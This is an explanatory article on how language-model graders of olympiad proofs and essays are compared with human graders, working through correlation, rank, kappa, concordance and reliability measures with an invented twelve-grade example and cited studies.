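# Comparing language-model graders with human graders: item correlation, model rankings and systematic leniency

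## What is compared when a language model grades proofs or essays

Language models now grade written work that only people used to grade, from olympiad proofs to student essays. A model that scores work in this way is usually called a judge. To test a judge, researchers give it work that human graders have already scored and compare the scores. They can compare the scores for each piece of work, or average each author's scores first and compare the averages. The same judge can do poorly on one comparison and perfectly on the other. A judge can also rank the authors correctly while scoring nearly all of them too high.

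In most research on proofs, language models also write the proofs being graded. To find out which of several models writes the best proofs, a developer collects their attempts at the same problems and has the judge score them. The models being tested are called the graded models, and one graded model's solution to one problem is called an item. The judge is a separate role, but a developer can use the same model for both.

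Checking the final answer is not enough to grade a proof. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a solution can reach the correct answer through gaps and unjustified claims, and that many proof problems have no final answer to check. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the problem is to find every strictly increasing function g, taking all real values, for which g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's model o3 tried linear functions, found g(x) = 5x, and gave this as the only solution. The answer is right, but the argument covers only linear functions and would earn little or nothing at a competition.

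### What the judge receives and what it returns

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) divides a grading item into four parts: a problem, a reference solution known to be correct, a candidate solution and a human score. The judge reads the first three and produces its own score.

Many set-ups add a marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses points on that problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where the task is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. A solver gets one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a pigeonhole argument, two for deducing that a related polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and two for proving the lemma that finishes the proof.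 Working through specific examples earns no points. A solution with a flawed lemma can get at most five points, and one that stops after the pigeonhole step can get at most three.

The judge's instructions come in a prompt. Luong and colleagues publish theirs in full. It casts the model as an expert grader for the International Mathematical Olympiad and supplies a general rubric with four possible scores:

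| Score | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 7 | A complete and rigorous solution, even if it also contains abandoned attempts |
| 6 | A sound core argument with minor errors or small gaps |
| 1 | Substantial progress of a kind that the problem's own guidelines mention |
| 0 | No such progress, or a fundamentally flawed argument |

After the rubric, the judge receives the problem, the reference solution, the guidelines for that problem (which override the general rubric) and the proposed solution. It must study the reference material, verify each step and assess how much real progress the solution makes before choosing a score. Its response ends with a line of the form "N out of 7", which a program extracts.

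Some judges get less help than this. Ma and colleagues compare four arrangements: reference solution and marking scheme together, the scheme alone, the reference alone, and neither. Ospanov and colleagues use only the first and last, which they call Full and Blind. In the blind arrangement the judge has to work out what a correct proof would need, which is harder than checking a solution against a scheme. An agreement figure therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and set of materials, and the same model may grade differently under another prompt.

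The scale from 0 to 7 comes from the olympiads themselves. Luong and colleagues explain that graders may reasonably differ over whether a claim has enough justification, and that such differences matter less on a finer scale than in a verdict of right or wrong. A finer scale also allows credit for partial progress. In practice, most olympiad solutions get either 5 to 7 points for being essentially correct or 0 to 2 for failing to solve the problem. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) instead grades university-level proofs in six steps from 0 to 1, with 0.9 for a proof whose only faults are in the exposition. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) grades proofs only as correct or incorrect.

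The judge and the human may choose from different sets of scores. Luong and colleagues restrict their judge to the four scores above, while their human experts may give any whole number from 0 to 7. If a proof deserves a 4 and a human gives it that score, the judge cannot match it, so the two will disagree even if neither makes a mistake.

Grading essays involves similar parts, but there is usually no single reference solution, and the judge works from the assignment and the marking criteria. The author is typically a student who submits one essay for one mark. Averages over many pieces of work are important when comparing models as authors, but they are of little use to that student.

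### Why anyone uses a judge

Expert grading takes a lot of time. Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 evaluators, all with at least some doctoral-level training, who spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,300 proofs, or roughly three quarters of an hour per proof. Wherever possible, two experts graded each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements. Dekoninck and colleagues aimed for volume, with 13 graders from olympiad backgrounds labelling 5,062 proofs in four weeks. They used a web interface built for speed, because spending hours on each problem was impractical. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician whose team paid experts to grade AI proofs, described the work to Scientific American as "kind of a painful, thankless task" (*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

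This expense recurs with every new model. *ScienceArena* (2026), a benchmark built on science olympiads, has olympiad medallists grade a sample of work and uses their grades to calibrate an automated judge, because the medallists cannot regrade every model update. Automated judges are needed even more in systems that improve their own proofs by writing, criticising and revising them, since these require a judgment at every round, as Grayzel notes.

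Language-model judges are cheaper than human graders. At the prices Grayzel paid in May 2026, grading a thousand proofs would cost about $1.60 with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and about $162 with Claude Opus 4.7. Universities have a related motive, since they are looking for ways to relieve the pressure on markers, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026).

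Proof assistants such as Lean offer another, more certain way to avoid human grading. They check a proof step by step, but someone must first write it in a formal language, so the text they check is not the one the student or model submitted. They also give no partial credit for a good idea with a gap in the argument. Grading ordinary mathematical prose out of 7 therefore still requires a person or a language-model judge.

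Human grading remains the standard against which model graders are judged. Luong and colleagues call expert evaluation the gold standard for proofs and base their main results on it. But experts also disagree and overlook errors, so a human score is a reference that can itself be wrong.

### Correlation, rank correlation and offset

Suppose there are *n* items. Write $x_i$ for the human score of item *i* and $y_i$ for the judge's score, with $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the two means. The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation coefficient:

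$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Each term in the numerator is the human score's difference from the human mean multiplied by the judge's score's difference from the judge's mean. The product is positive when both scores fall on the same side of their means and negative when they fall on opposite sides. The denominator scales the total so that *r* lies between −1 and 1.

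A correlation of *r* = 1 means that the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, but the two scores in each pair need not be equal. For example, a judge that halved every human score would have a correlation of 1 with the humans, yet it would give a flawless proof 3.5 out of 7. Adding the same number of points to all of a judge's scores also leaves *r* unchanged.

Kendall's tau drops the sizes of the scores and keeps only their order. Take any two items. If the human and the judge both score the same one higher, the pair is concordant; if they put the two in opposite orders, it is discordant. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs, and no ties,

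$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The denominator is the total number of pairs, so tau is 1 when the two orders match completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ties are common on a scale with only eight values, and a variant called tau-b allows for them:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_x)(N-T_y)}}$$

Here *N* is the total number of pairs, $T_x$ is the number of pairs the humans scored equally, and $T_y$ is the number the judge scored equally.

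Neither coefficient can reveal a judge that is too generous across the board. For that there is the offset, the mean of judge score minus human score:

$$\text{offset} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - x_i)$$

Ma and colleagues call the same quantity bias. A positive offset means that the judge scores higher on average, and a tendency to do this is called leniency. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the offset, so it also helps to look at the mean absolute error, which averages the differences without their signs. Other measures of agreement include versions of percentage agreement and of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

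All of these formulas accept any list of paired numbers. They measure item-level agreement when applied to single grades and model-level agreement when applied to one average per graded model. Published work often calls both kinds of result "correlation", so it helps to check which numbers went into the formula.

### Twelve grades worked through

An invented example shows how much the two levels can differ. Three graded models, A, B and C, each solve four problems, and a human and a judge score all 12 solutions from 0 to 7.

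| Graded model | Scored by | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| A | Judge | 5 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B | Human | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 |
| B | Judge | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3.25 |
| C | Human | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| C | Judge | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.75 |

The judge matches the human on four of the 12 individual grades. Three others are five points too high. The judge gives 5 to A's solution to problem 4 and to C's solution to problem 3, both of which the human gave 0, and it gives 6 to B's solution to problem 3, which the human gave 1. On problem 1, where all three models did well, the judge's grades are all too low. The absolute differences for the 12 grades add up to 24, so the mean absolute error is 2 points on a seven-point scale.

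For the correlation, the human mean is 2.5 and the judge's mean is 3.5. A's solution to problem 4 has a human score 2.5 below the mean and a judge score 1.5 above it, so it contributes −3.75 to the sum on top. Over all 12 items that sum comes to 41. The squared distances add up to 99 for the human and 65 for the judge, which gives

$$r = \frac{41}{\sqrt{99 \times 65}} \approx 0.51$$

Rank agreement is even weaker. The 12 items form 66 pairs, of which 33 are concordant, 14 are discordant, and the rest involve a tie. The human ties 14 pairs and the judge ties 8, leaving 52 and 58 untied pairs respectively, so tau-b is (33 − 14) / √(52 × 58), or about 0.35.

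On average, the human gives models A, B and C scores of 3.5, 2.25 and 1.75, and the judge gives them 4.5, 3.25 and 2.75. Each of the judge's averages is exactly one point higher, so the offset is +1. The three pairs of averages therefore lie on a straight line, and *r* is 1. Both graders rank A above B and B above C, so all three pairs of models are concordant and tau is also 1.

Nothing about the judge has changed between the two calculations. Its errors on A's four solutions are −2, +1, 0 and +5; on B's they are −3, +2, +5 and 0; on C's, −1, 0, +5 and 0. Each set adds up to +4. Averaging hides how the errors fall within a set and keeps only the total, and here the totals are equal. (Real totals are never this tidy, but averaging does tend to cancel errors that point in different directions.)

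Whether this judge is good enough depends on how its grades are used. A teacher or student who needs reliable single grades cannot trust it, because a worthless proof has a fair chance of getting 5 out of 7. Subtracting the extra point from every grade would make the three averages exact but would not fix this problem, since *r* would stay at 0.51 and the mean absolute error would rise from 2 to about 2.2.

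A developer choosing between A, B and C needs only the ranking, and the judge gets it right on these four problems. The absolute level also matters, because benchmarks for proofs often report the share of available points that a model earns, and readers take that share as a measure of how much mathematics the model can do. A earns 14 of 28 points, or 50 per cent, by the human's marks and 64 per cent by the judge's.

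## Measuring agreement on single grades

A short calculation shows why adding points to every judge score, or halving them all, leaves Pearson's *r* unchanged. Replace each judge score $y_i$ with $a + by_i$, where *a* is any constant and *b* is positive. The judge's mean becomes $a + b\bar{y}$, so the distance of each score from the mean becomes

$$(a + by_i) - (a + b\bar{y}) = b(y_i - \bar{y})$$

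The constant has dropped out, and the factor *b* cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of *r*. Pearson's *r* is therefore unchanged by leniency that raises all scores equally, or by compression that shrinks all the gaps between them in proportion. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (Vallejos, 2026) contrasts correlation with agreement, which requires every point in a plot of one set of scores against the other to lie on the 45-degree line through the origin, where the two scores are equal.

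Uneven leniency is different. A judge that is generous only to some of the weak proofs scatters the points, and *r* falls.

### Splitting the error into three parts

The mean squared error, the average of $(y_i - x_i)^2$, does register leniency, and it splits into parts that show what kind of error a judge makes. Write *d* for the offset and $s_x$ and $s_y$ for the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, dividing by *n*. The average square of any set of numbers equals their squared mean plus their variance. For the differences $y_i - x_i$, the mean is *d*, so

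$$\text{MSE} = d^2 + \operatorname{Var}(y - x) = d^2 + s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2rs_xs_y$$

Adding and subtracting $2s_xs_y$ completes the square:

$$\text{MSE} = d^2 + (s_y - s_x)^2 + 2s_xs_y(1 - r)$$

The $d^2$ term is the error from the offset. The middle term is the error from using a wider or narrower range than the humans, and the last is the scatter of the scores around a line. Only the last term contains *r*.

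In the worked table, *d* is 1, $s_x$ is 2.87, $s_y$ is 2.33 and *r* is 0.51. The three terms are 1, 0.30 and 6.54, which add up to 7.83 before rounding. The direct calculation gives the same result, since the 12 squared differences sum to 94, and 94/12 is 7.83. Scatter makes up 83 per cent of this judge's error and the offset 13 per cent.

A hypothetical generous judge grades the same 12 proofs. It gives 4 wherever the human gave 0, 5 wherever the human gave 1, and the human's own grade for every 6 and 7. Its offset is +2.67 and its mean squared error is 10.67, of which 7.11 comes from the offset, 3.26 from the narrower range and 0.30 from scatter. The generous judge has a larger error than the erratic judge in the original table, but its error follows a simple pattern, and its *r* is 0.95.

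### Order without distance

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is Pearson's *r* calculated on ranks instead of scores, with tied items given the average of the ranks they occupy. The erratic judge's $\rho$ is 0.40. A common shortcut, $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / n(n^2-1)$, where $d_i$ is here the difference between an item's two ranks, assumes no ties and would give 0.44. Spearman's coefficient takes account of how many places apart two items are, whereas Kendall's tau-b only counts whether each pair is in the right order. The two can differ substantially on the same grades, so a $\rho$ from one paper and a tau from another are not comparable.

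Both rank measures ignore any change to the scores that keeps their order, even a nonlinear one, which is useful for some essay scales. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had a judge mark German law exam answers out of 100, then converted the marks to the official scale of 0 to 18. The conversion is not linear, since a pass requires 50 of the 100 raw points but only 4 of the 18 grade points. A conversion like this can change *r*, but it affects $\rho$ only where it merges different raw marks into one grade. Nagl and colleagues report an *r* of 0.76 between judge and human grading, and a kappa of 0.60.

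### Kappa and the agreement expected by chance

Cohen's kappa starts from the share of items on which two graders give exactly the same grade, $P_o$, and subtracts the share expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each grader's totals stayed the same but the grades were assigned to proofs at random. In the worked table, the human gave 0 to four of the 12 proofs and the erratic judge gave 0 to two, so both would give 0 to the same proof with probability 4/12 × 2/12. Summing this product over all grades gives a $P_e$ of 0.14. The two graders actually agree on 4/12 of the proofs, or 0.33, so kappa is 0.23.

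This measure is crude for a scale from 0 to 7, because it counts a 6 in place of a 7 as heavily as a 5 in place of a 0. Weighted kappa instead gives each disagreement a weight that grows with its size. It equals one minus the ratio of the average observed weight to the average weight expected by chance. An error of five points counts five times as much as an error of one point with linear weights, and 25 times as much with quadratic weights.

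The choice of weights is a convention, and it can change kappa considerably. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two observers rated a teacher on 35 points of classroom practice. Unweighted kappa was 0.61, linear kappa 0.68 and quadratic kappa 0.77. For the erratic judge, the three values are 0.23, 0.36 and 0.47.

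### Lin's concordance coefficient

Lin's concordance correlation coefficient came from the study of measuring instruments, where two devices should give the same reading and not merely related ones. In the notation used here, it is

$$\rho_c = \frac{2rs_xs_y}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + d^2}$$

For the erratic judge this is 6.83/14.67, or 0.47, the same as quadratic weighted kappa. The match is no accident. With quadratic weights, the average observed disagreement is simply the mean squared error, 7.83. For the chance value, pair each of the 12 human scores with each of the 12 judge scores. Over these 144 pairs the two sets of scores are uncorrelated, so the average squared difference is $s_x^2 + s_y^2 + d^2$, or 14.67. Quadratic kappa is therefore 1 − 7.83/14.67. Since the mean squared error is the same sum minus $2rs_xs_y$, the subtraction leaves exactly Lin's formula. (Some software divides variances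 by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which here changes only the third decimal place.)

As Vallejos shows, Lin's coefficient also equals *r* multiplied by a factor that is at most 1 and shrinks as the means or the standard deviations move apart. The product is 0.51 × 0.91, or about 0.46, for the erratic judge and 0.95 × 0.37, or about 0.35, for the generous judge. The generous judge therefore has the lower concordance despite its much higher correlation.

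### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats each score as a sum of parts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the score of item *i* by grader *j* as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_i$ is the quality of the item, $\beta_j$ is how generous the grader is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. An ICC is roughly the share of the variation that comes from the items. The consistency form leaves $\beta_j$ out of the calculation, so a constant offset does no harm. For two graders it reduces to $2rs_xs_y/(s_x^2 + s_y^2)$, which is Lin's formula without the offset. The absolute-agreement form counts differences in generosity as error. For two graders and *n* items it is

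$$\frac{M_{\text{items}} - M_{\text{rest}}}{M_{\text{items}} + M_{\text{rest}} + 2(M_{\text{graders}} - M_{\text{rest}})/n}$$

The three quantities *M*, called mean squares, measure variation between items, variation between graders and the remaining variation. For the erratic judge they are 11.18, 6 and 3.73, which gives 7.45/15.29, or 0.49. The consistency form gives 0.50.

The label "ICC" is therefore incomplete on its own. Another version applies to the average score of a panel and is usually higher, because averaging reduces the noise from individual graders. *Metric Match* (2026) lists separate formulas for one grader and for a panel.

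### Two judges, opposite verdicts

| Measure | Erratic judge | Generous judge |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | +1.00 | +2.67 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Same grade | 33% | 33% |
| Within one point | 50% | 33% |
| Pearson's *r* | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa, all grades | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Cohen's kappa, pass or fail (pass = 6 or more) | 0.14 | 1.00 |
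| Quadratic weighted kappa and Lin's coefficient | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The erratic judge does better on average error, on the share of grades within one point and on the measures that penalise an offset. The generous judge does better on every measure that depends on order, and it makes no pass/fail mistakes because its extra points never lift a failed proof to 6. It is the better choice for selecting correct proofs, but not for reporting what share of the marks a model earned, at least until its scores are corrected.

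Mean absolute error and the share of grades within one point have the advantage of using units a teacher would recognise, but neither shows whether an error matters. If the pass mark is 6, a judge that gives 6 to a proof worth 5 is within one point but has passed a proof that should fail.

De Raadt and colleagues, by contrast, found that it hardly mattered in their data whether one used Pearson, Spearman, Kendall, the consistency ICC or quadratic kappa. They also showed that quadratic kappa can never exceed the consistency ICC, which can never exceed *r*, and that the three are close when the graders have similar means and standard deviations. Two teachers trained on the same criteria may well meet that condition, but a language model and a human panel often do not. For the generous judge, quadratic kappa is 0.35, the consistency ICC is 0.62 and *r* is 0.95.

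In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a language model counted the errors in summaries of patients' records, and an annotator decided which of these errors were real. The two counts correlated strongly, with a Spearman's $\rho$ of 0.77, but agreed poorly, with a Lin's coefficient of 0.10 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.11. On average, the model reported 4.3 too many errors per summary. The 95 per cent limits of agreement, which are the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, were −25.7 and +34.3.

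The paper attributes the low concordance to over-reporting, but those limits imply that the average excess accounts for only about 7 per cent of the mean squared error, most of which comes from the judge's counts varying far more than the annotator's. In one summary, the judge reported 100 errors and the annotator confirmed five of them. That single case lowered Pearson's *r* to 0.51 but barely changed the rank correlation. The paper recommends using the judge to rank summaries, not to measure error rates.

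Comparing a rank measure with an absolute one can also rule an offset out. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared several language-model judges with one another using Spearman's $\rho$ and Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient for absolute scores. Agreement was often low, and the two measures were nearly identical. If some judges had merely been stricter than others, the rank correlations would have been clearly higher. These judges disagreed about which answers were better. (No human scores entered that comparison, so it cannot show which judge was right.)

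### What narrow ranges do

Suppose a judge's score is the human score plus random error with a standard deviation of one point. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{s_x}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + 1}}$$

If a judge's scores equal the human scores plus independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, *r* depends on how much the human scores vary. It is 0.95 when their standard deviation is 3, but for more uniform work it falls to 0.71 at a standard deviation of 1 and 0.45 at 0.5, even though the judge is equally accurate in all three cases. Lin's coefficient, quadratic kappa and both forms of ICC also fall, because they too compare the error with the variation between items, while mean absolute error stays the same.

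Li and colleagues found this pattern in real scores. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks and had 12 graduate students and six language models score all 150 on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. They compared the average human score with the average model score. On the 0–5 scale, scores for MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, had the smallest mean absolute error of the six, 8.5 per cent of the scale, but also the lowest ICC, 0.52. Scores for ToxiGen, which concerns toxic language, had a larger error, 13 per cent, but an ICC of 0.86. Li and colleagues explain that a judge can stay close to the human average on every item and still miss the differences between items.

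Olympiad proofs usually have the opposite problem. Most human grades lie near the top or bottom of the scale, so $s_x$ is large. A judge can then reach a high correlation by separating solved problems from unsolved ones, even if it is poor at telling a 5 from a 7.

Li and colleagues mainly asked which scale brings models closest to humans. Over all 150 items, the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.84 on 0–100 and 0.81 on 0–10. Doubling every score would leave the ICC unchanged, so these differences must come from how people and models used the scales. They are modest, though, and the best scale varied by task, with 0–10 best for MT-Bench and 0–100 best for sentence similarity. The pooled figures also overstate how well the judges agree with humans, since three of the six benchmarks had an ICC below 0.6 on the 0–5 scale. Pooling gives the judges credit for differences between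 tasks as well as within them, and pooling different problems can inflate agreement on proofs in the same way.

### What skewed grades do

When nearly all the work gets the same grade, kappa can be very low even if the graders agree almost all the time. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal issues from court judgments, reports ratings of how well-formed the summaries were. The ratings matched exactly 78.6 per cent of the time and were never more than one point apart, yet kappa was −0.11. These figures would result if one rater gave the top mark to 24 of 28 summaries, the other gave it to 26, and they never marked down the same summary. Chance agreement would then be 80.6 per cent, slightly higher than the actual agreement, which makes kappa negative.

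Some researchers respond by dropping kappa. For validation sets that are skewed by design, including one where annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 items, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK is a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two categories, so it equals $2P_o - 1$. AC1's estimate of chance agreement shrinks as ratings become more concentrated in one category.

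These alternatives have a serious drawback for grading, because they can give scores well above 0 to a judge that cannot tell good proofs from bad. In a sample of 200 olympiad solutions that Grayzel used, humans failed 71.5 per cent, so a judge that failed everything would agree with them that often. Its kappa would rightly be 0, but its PABAK would be 0.43 and its AC1 0.62. In the worked table, the erratic judge's pass/fail decisions match the human's on eight of 12 proofs, as many as if it had failed all 12.

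A low kappa on very skewed data is thus not simply an artefact, because a sample with only a few items of the rare kind gives little evidence that the graders can recognise them. The remedy is to grade more of those items. Sometimes it also helps to measure agreement on a different unit. *CliniCIRCA* compares judge and annotator on whether a whole summary contains any error, which 35 per cent do, and at that level kappa and AC1 no longer diverge.

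Raw agreement can be misleadingly high even without extreme skew. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all of them. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85 per cent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51, which implies that chance alone would produce 69 per cent agreement.

### What ties do

Judges and humans often use different numbers of grades. A judge that can give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 has to give the same grade to some proofs that a human grades differently, so its tau-b cannot reach 1 even if it never puts two proofs in the wrong order. De Raadt and colleagues note that tau-b suits graders who use the same number of possible values. Of the 435 expert-graded proofs in ProofBench, a set published by Ma and colleagues, 122 have human grades from 2 to 5, which such a judge cannot give. Grayzel therefore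 treats the rank correlations on that set as lower limits.

Averaging several runs of the same judge produces more distinct scores and fewer ties. Gao, Hu and colleagues averaged up to ten runs of language-model judges that scored summaries and translations (*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, 2024). Item-level Pearson and Spearman correlations with human scores rose as the number of possible scores grew, while Kendall's tau hardly changed. Two judges' Pearson correlations can therefore differ partly because one team averaged more runs.

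Gao and colleagues also give a reason to keep Pearson's *r*. They compared 12 combinations of correlation coefficient and grouping for ranking 32 automatic scoring methods. Pearson's *r* over all items together was the best at telling the methods apart and the most stable when they split the data in half. These are advantages for comparing methods, but a large constant offset in a method's scores does not lower *r*.

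### How much a kappa test adds to correlation

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) required judges to pass both a correlation test and a kappa test. In the study, 54 language models scored 1,994 short answers against reference answers as wrong, partly right or right, and three people also scored each answer. Thirty-six models passed the correlation test by reaching an *r* of at least 0.80 with the average human score. To pass the kappa test, a model's average kappa with the three people could be no more than one standard deviation below the people's average kappa with one another, which was about 0.80. Twenty-seven of the 36 passed.

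Han and colleagues justify the second test with a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low and has an *r* of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. None of the 54 real judges fits this pattern. The nine that passed on correlation but failed on kappa had the lowest correlations of all those that passed the first test, from 0.800 to 0.823, so raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges. In this experiment, the kappa test had the same effect as a stricter correlation threshold and did not uncover a different kind of fault. The scale may be part of the reason, since three grades for short factual answers leave less room for consistent leniency than eight grades for a proof.

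The number 27 also depends on the cut-off. If judges had been allowed to fall 1.96 standard deviations below the human average, 33 of the 36 would have passed. Results near the cut-off are partly arbitrary because Han and colleagues recalculate the human baseline for each judge. For example, Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754, while Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753.

### Cheap and expensive judges of proofs

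For proofs, the choice of measure changes the ranking of the judges. Grayzel compared three cheap open-weight models with two frontier models on 200 of the 1,000 solutions that Luong and colleagues published with human grades. A score of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

| Judge | Pass/fail agreement | Kappa | Spearman's $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
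| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Failing everything | 71.5% | 0 | – |

GPT-OSS-120B ranks first on pass/fail agreement but last on rank correlation. Its two-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on pass/fail agreement could be due to chance (90 per cent interval −2 to +6 points). Over four runs, its agreement ranged from 83 to 87.5 per cent. Grayzel therefore claims only that two of the cheap judges are no worse than the frontier models on pass or fail, within a margin of five points. The result held when he resampled whole problems, a stricter test because the 200 solutions answer only 30 problems.

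The frontier models' advantage in ranking is less certain. When Grayzel ran the cheap judges on all 1,000 solutions, their rank correlations rose to between 0.70 and 0.74, level with the frontier models' correlations on 200 solutions. He did not run the frontier models on the full set, so the original gap may be due to the small sample.

The full set also shows that a lenient judge can rank proofs well and still pass too many of them. Gemma-4-31B had the highest rank correlation of the three cheap judges, 0.74, but the lowest pass/fail agreement, 80 per cent. On a sample of 400 solutions its offset was about +0.5 points. Over the full 1,000 it passed 95 per cent of the proofs that humans passed, but also 183 that humans failed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an offset of about −0.8 and the highest pass/fail agreement of the three, 87 per cent. On ProofBench, however, Gemma agreed with humans more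 than DeepSeek did, as its kappa rose to 0.73 and DeepSeek's fell to 0.61.

Grayzel also combined the three cheap judges in two ways, passing a proof either when all three passed it or when a majority did. Humans had also passed 86 per cent of the proofs that the unanimous rule passed, against 74 per cent for the majority vote. But the unanimous rule missed more good proofs, finding 78 per cent of those that humans passed, while the majority vote found 91 per cent. Of the 45 proofs that the unanimous rule passed and humans failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. Much of the apparent leniency here therefore comes from the judges' scale, which lacked those grades, so the judges had to choose between 1 and 6.

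### High agreement and false findings

Researchers often cite high agreement to justify using a judge's scores in place of human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated significance tests on raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect".

Splitting the error into offset, range and scatter suggests why. Suppose a researcher compares essays written with two tools, and the judge gives a fifth of a point too much to the longer essays that one tool encourages. If the judge's scores are noisy, the noise hides this bias, but if they otherwise follow the human scores closely, the researcher's test will show a difference between the tools that human graders would not have found. Every item-level coefficient would still look excellent, because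 a fifth of a point is small compared with the differences between essays.

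## How far human graders agree with each other

Two experts who grade the same proof often give it different marks, which limits how closely any judge can match their scores. The coefficients in the previous section don't account for this disagreement.

### Reliability and the ceiling on correlation

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in exams, writes each observed score as a true score plus an error, $x_i = t_i + e_i$. The true score is the average that item *i* would get from a very large number of graders of the same kind. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, their variances add up, and reliability is the share that comes from the true scores:

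$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\operatorname{Var}(t) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

Now suppose that a perfect judge gives every item its true score. The errors contribute nothing to its covariance with the human scores, which is therefore just Var(*t*), and its correlation with them is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(t)\operatorname{Var}(x)}} = \sqrt{R}$$

This lowering of a correlation by noise is called attenuation. The judge makes no mistakes, yet its correlation stays below 1.

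Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, applies the formula to SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For relevance, the average of the three ratings has a reliability of 0.713, so the ceiling on a judge's correlation with that average is √0.713, or about 0.845. A language-model judge reached 0.594. Dividing this by the ceiling gives 0.70, an estimate of the judge's correlation with the experts' true scores, so noise in the human ratings explains only part of the judge's shortfall.

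More graders raise the ceiling, because averaging *k* independent graders divides the error variance by *k*. If Var(*e*) is the error variance of one grader, the ceiling in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) becomes

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)}{\operatorname{Var}(t) + \operatorname{Var}(e)/k}}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula expresses the same result in terms of $R_1$, the reliability of one grader:

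$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

In SummEval, one expert's relevance rating has a reliability of 0.453, and averaging three experts' ratings raises this to 0.713. The ceiling on a grader's correlation with the human ratings is 0.67 with one expert, 0.845 with three, 0.90 with five and 0.94 with ten, so the first few extra experts help most.

Averaging removes only the errors that graders make independently. If all three experts overlook the same flaw, the mistake stays in the average and the formula counts it as part of the true score. Contact between graders can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. SummEval's experts rated the summaries twice, the second time with access to their colleagues' first scores, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may come from experts correcting mistakes and some from deferring to colleagues, so the 0.845 ceiling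 may be too high.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling from the individual ratings. The method uses the disagreement about each item to estimate the noise variance of its average rating, then subtracts the mean noise variance from the variance of the averages to estimate Var(*t*). Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

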